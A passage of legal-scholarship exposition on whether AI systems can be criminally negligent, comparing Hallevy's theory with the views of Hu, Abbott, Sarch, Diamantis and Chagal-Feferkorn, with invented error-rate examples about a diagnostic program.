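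Hu criticized Hallevy's step from corporations to robots. Giannini reports that Hu also faults him for not explaining why society should use criminal law on robots at all. Hu would limit liability to robots that can make nontrivial moral decisions, can communicate those decisions to humans, and are permitted to act without immediate supervision. This is a much higher threshold than awareness. For example, a car that reads signs perfectly but cannot communicate why it chose one course of action over another would meet Hallevy's test but not Hu's.

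Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend object in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016) that robots cannot understand punishment. They argue that punishing a robot lacks the blame that separates punishment from repair. Hallevy can accept much of this, since he does not rely on retribution for machines, and a system need not understand retraining to benefit from it. But he then has to explain why retraining should follow a criminal conviction when an engineer could do it without one. Hu criticizes Gless, Silverman and Weigend for considering only existing robots. An AI agent that can read a rule and revise its plans might also take a threatened penalty into account, whether or not it understands blame. If so, Hallevy gave up on deterrence too early, and the case for applying strict liability to such agents is stronger than the one he made.

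In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) weigh the drawbacks of punishing AI against other options. According to Giannini, they conclude that one could build a coherent theory of punishing AI, but that doing so would be a bad idea because less disruptive alternatives exist. The alternatives they consider include a minimal extension of criminal law and moderate changes to civil liability. For the speeding car, a legislature might put pressure on someone who can fix the problem by making it an offense for a company to let its speed-limit data go out of date, or by making it easier for an injured pedestrian to sue.

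An AI system can be incapacitated without being convicted. Abbott and Sarch begin with the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot whose creator gave it $100 in bitcoin each week to spend for an art exhibition. Its purchases included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The Swiss police took the bot into custody without first having to establish whether it was capable of awareness.

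## Should a machine be compared with a reasonable human or a reasonable machine?

Hallevy's last question about negligence, as Giannini quotes it, is whether "a reasonable person" could have been aware of the fact that the AI system missed. A reasonable doctor and a reasonable program would detect different things in the same patient's file, so the verdict on a diagnostic system may depend on which one the court compares it with.

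### Whom does Hallevy mean?

The wording could refer to a human, a human with the defendant's own abilities, or another AI system. A human is the most natural reading, because Hallevy works from existing criminal law, where the reasonable person is a human being. A special standard for machines would be a new rule, and no heading in the 2015 book's treatment of negligence refers to one.

A supporter of a reasonable-AI standard could reply that the law already treats corporations as persons, so a court that accepts an AI system as an offender could also compare it with a reasonable AI system. This argument would add to Hallevy's theory, and his three questions contain no evidence that he made it.

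Courts have mostly resisted adjusting the reasonable person standard to the defendant's abilities. In *The Reasonable Computer*, an article on tort law (the civil law of compensation for injuries), Abbott (2018) cites the 1837 English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*. The defense wanted the court to judge a man of below-average intelligence by what people like him would do. The court refused because such a standard would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual".

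A standard fully adjusted to a machine's sensors, training and blind spots would excuse every error. Hallevy has less need to adjust the standard because his capacity test already protects a system that could not have noticed the relevant kind of fact.

### Four comparators

If the machine is compared with a human, the court asks whether an ordinary careful adult would have noticed what the machine missed. This works well for tasks that most adults can do, such as driving, because pedestrians can then expect the same care from human and machine drivers. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) argues that the reasonable person is a useful guide for AI behavior where human behavior has set the norm, since American law already holds the people whom the models emulate to that standard. Rane discusses how AI systems should behave but not when to convict them.

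The ordinary human is a lenient standard for any machine with better senses or more stamina. If Hallevy's robot guard overlooked an intruder whom a tired human guard would also have missed, the court would acquit it, even though the robot does not get tired. The standard is extremely low for skilled work. Most adults cannot diagnose a blood clot, so nearly any medical program would meet it.

Courts could hold a machine to the standard of a human professional. They already compare doctors with other doctors, and they could compare a diagnostic program with a careful doctor who had the same file. Chagal-Feferkorn, a legal scholar, points out that a patient may get the same wrong diagnosis from a physician or an algorithm, yet tort law applies very different rules to the two because it has traditionally treated algorithms as mere tools. A shared professional standard would protect the patient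 equally in either case.

Comparing a machine with a reasonable doctor is harsh on a machine that makes mistakes no doctor would make, even if it catches much that doctors miss. The comparison is lenient where the machine has an advantage. A program trained on a million scans might overlook a pattern it had easily detected in other patients, and the court would excuse it because no doctor could have seen the pattern.

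**A comparable AI system.** Under this test, the court asks what a careful system of the same kind would have noticed. This suits a machine's actual abilities but favors an industry with low standards. If every developer trained its system on records from older patients, every system might miss clots in young patients, and none would be negligent. Courts have sometimes refused to let a profession set its own standard. Abbott cites *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 US case in which the court held that the usual practice of eye doctors did not excuse a failure to test for glaucoma.

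A court would also find it hard to decide which systems are comparable. It could group them by purpose, release date, price or the data they learned from. A general-purpose model that answers medical questions may or may not belong in the same group as a program that a hospital bought to read scans. Some systems in the group may run on the same underlying model as the defendant and would then share many of its errors. If the court defines the group too narrowly, it will have no other system to compare with the defendant.

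Comparing a system with the best available AI system favors the injured patient and the company with the leading product. It gives every other developer a reason to catch up, but it also makes every other system negligent whenever the leader would have done better. The standard rises with each new model, so a program that was the best in March could be negligent in April without having changed. A court would at least have to use the models available on the day of the error, not those available by the time of the trial.

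Abbott would eventually judge *people* by what a computer would have done, except where no suitable computer existed, the defendant could not get one, the cost was prohibitive, or an overriding interest, such as a rule requiring a human operator, prevented its use. These exceptions make sense for a hospital, which chooses its software, but little sense for the software itself, because a program cannot replace itself with a better one. A failure to buy the best system looks more like the hospital's negligence than the program's.

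### An example with invented figures

Suppose that a diagnostic system misses 4 of every 100 blood clots, while doctors miss 10 and the best rival system misses 1. Suppose also that two other rivals miss 6 and 8, the second of these being an old product, and that an ordinary adult would miss 80. All of these figures are invented. If the court simply compares error rates, it gets these verdicts:

| Comparator | Clots missed per 100 | Verdict on the system that misses 4 |
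|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | 80 | Not negligent |
| Doctors | 10 | Not negligent |
| All three rivals, on average | 5 | Not negligent |
| The rivals without the old product, on average | 3.5 | Negligent |
| Best rival | 1 | Negligent |

The verdict changes if the court drops one old product from the group, so the lawyers would spend much of the trial arguing about which systems to include. Even the figure for doctors is less useful than it looks, because a reasonable doctor is careful and the average includes tired or careless doctors.

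In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes a tort standard that compares an algorithm with both humans and machines. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injury more often than the combined rate for all the people and AI systems that do the same job. He considers human behavior alone too low a standard for tasks at which machines can and should do better, and he notes that many fields have too few algorithms to provide a baseline.

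If we exclude the two weaker rivals and assume that doctors handle 80 percent of the cases and the best rival and our system handle 10 percent each, the combined rate is 8.5 misses per 100, so our system is not negligent. If the best rival later handles 80 percent, with doctors and our system at 10 percent each, the combined rate falls to 2.2, and the same system is negligent. Diamantis considers it an advantage that the legal standard becomes stricter as algorithms improve and spread.

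The proposal is less useful where there is only one algorithm. If a system with miss rate *a* handles a share *s* of the cases, and doctors with miss rate *d* handle the rest, the combined rate is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*d*. The system's rate is higher than this only if *a* is higher than *d*. The combined rate provides a baseline, as Diamantis intends, but the verdict is always the same as in a comparison with doctors alone, which he thinks is too lenient.

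### Why error rates do not answer Hallevy's question

Hallevy asks about one fact in one case. Suppose that the 10 clots doctors miss are all in patients with no outward symptoms. The system finds those 10 from blood tests, but it misses clots in 4 patients with a swollen leg and a recent long flight, whom any careful doctor would have sent for another test. The system finds six more clots per hundred than doctors do, but if it is compared with a careful doctor, it is negligent in all four cases it misses.

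Even a system that misses half of all clots would not be negligent for missing one that left no trace in the file, because nobody could have noticed it. Error rates are good evidence of whether a hospital should use a system, and they may help to show that the system can generally detect clots, but they do not show whether a reasonable person would have noticed a particular clot.

The four patients died of something a doctor would have caught, and their families would take little comfort from knowing that the system saved other people. That makes a case for convicting the system, even though convicting one that does better than doctors overall may seem perverse. In this example the hospital could have avoided every miss by having a doctor read the file as well, which suggests that the fault lies at least partly with whoever decided to rely on the software alone.

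Abbott uses error rates and individual acts for different purposes. He writes that under current US law, the supplier of a computer that injures someone is likely to be strictly liable. He would apply the more lenient negligence rule if the supplier showed that the computer was safer on average than a person. The court would then consider what the computer did in the case at hand, not how well it was designed.

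Abbott illustrates how a court could make the comparison with a human driver who, traveling at 40 miles per hour, hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. If the same model of car stops in about 100 feet when driven by software, the human would be liable under the standard Abbott foresees once computers are safer than people. The test would eventually apply to machines as well, so a court could compare a self-driving Audi's stopping time with those of self-driving Volvos. Abbott leaves open whether the standard should be the customary, the average or the safest technology.

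For a diagnostic system, the court could run the patient's file through rival programs and see which of them found the clot. This is an advantage of an AI comparator, because the court cannot run the same test on a hypothetical doctor. The test is less simple than Abbott expected in 2018, when he described computers as largely following fixed rules. Many current models give different answers to the same question, so a rival might find the clot in seven runs out of ten, and the court would have to decide whether a reasonable system would have found it.

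The larger difficulty is that Abbott's test concerns conduct, while Hallevy's concerns awareness. Abbott writes that it makes no difference to an accident victim what a computer was "thinking", and adds in a footnote that, in criminal law terms, he is interested in the *actus reus* and not the *mens rea*. Two cars might each hit a child, one because it never detected the child and the other because it detected the child but drove on to save time. Abbott's test treats them alike if a reasonable driver would have stopped. Under Hallevy's theory, the first car may be negligent, while the second may have general intent.

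Chagal-Feferkorn argues in *How Can I Tell If My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2020) that reasonableness is generally compatible with self-learning algorithms, and proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard for tort law that accounts for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions. Such a standard could avoid condemning a machine merely because its mistakes look strange to people. But adopting it would be a deliberate change to the law, so the proposal gives more support to legislatures that want to write a rule for machines than to Hallevy's claim about existing rules.

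### From civil to criminal negligence

These tort proposals are mainly about who pays. Abbott would have the manufacturer and others in the supply chain pay for the computer's negligence, since computers own no property, and Diamantis addresses corporate liability. A criminal conviction also condemns the offender, so criminal law usually requires more than negligence. *Awareness and the recklessness/negligence distinction* points out that many serious crimes require at least recklessness. For those crimes, the choice between a reasonable human and a reasonable machine does not arise.

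When negligence is enough for a conviction, criminal law often requires a gross departure from reasonable care, as in the Model Penal Code and the English law of manslaughter by negligence. The system in the example finds 96 out of 100 clots and the best rival finds 99, so the system misses four times as many. It is hard to say whether this is a gross departure, because the difference is large when measured by clots missed but small when measured by clots found, and the prosecution and defense would each cite the measure that helped their case.

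Whether a departure is gross is easier to judge in a single case. Overlooking a swollen leg and a long flight might be gross for a doctor, but missing a faint pattern that only the newest program can detect is not. A court that requires a gross departure is therefore most likely to convict a machine for errors that no competent person would make. It would not convict a machine merely for falling behind the latest model, which removes much of the unfairness of a rising standard.

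The standard of proof has a similar effect, because a civil claimant has to show only that negligence is more likely than not. If the invented figures came from a test on 100 clots, the system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 percent, and the difference between 4 misses and 1 could easily be chance. Such a result might persuade a civil court, together with other evidence, but it would leave a reasonable doubt in a criminal one. A larger test could remove the doubt about the rates, but not the doubt about what a reasonable doctor would have noticed in one patient.

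Abbott's wish to judge people by the standard of computers shows why courts should be careful about moving a tort standard into criminal law. He accepts that people would become "essentially strictly liable" for accidents, because even their best efforts would fall short of the machine's. In tort, a driver or an insurer would pay for the harm, but in criminal law a doctor could be convicted despite doing everything a good doctor can do. Lesser AI systems would also become essentially strictly liable if they were judged against the best available system, and Hallevy's distinction between negligence and strict liability would largely disappear.

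A criminal court that applied Hallevy's theory would therefore do best to compare a diagnostic system with a careful doctor, and to use rival programs only as evidence of what could have been detected. Some machines, like the robot guard, would be acquitted even though they could have done better. Civil courts and regulators could still hold the makers of these machines to a stricter standard.

A machine that grossly departs from the standard is not necessarily to blame. In work reviewed by Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the philosopher George Sher argues that people are responsible for falling below an objective standard when their unawareness results from their own attitudes, dispositions and traits. A blind spot acquired in training is arguably one of a program's traits, but a corrupted patient file is not. Sher's account would help a court distinguish the two only if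 a program's learned habits count as dispositions in the sense that matters for blame. In 2018, Abbott saw no benefit in punishing computers. Abbott and Sarch also reject such punishment, but allow that it might deter others and express condemnation.
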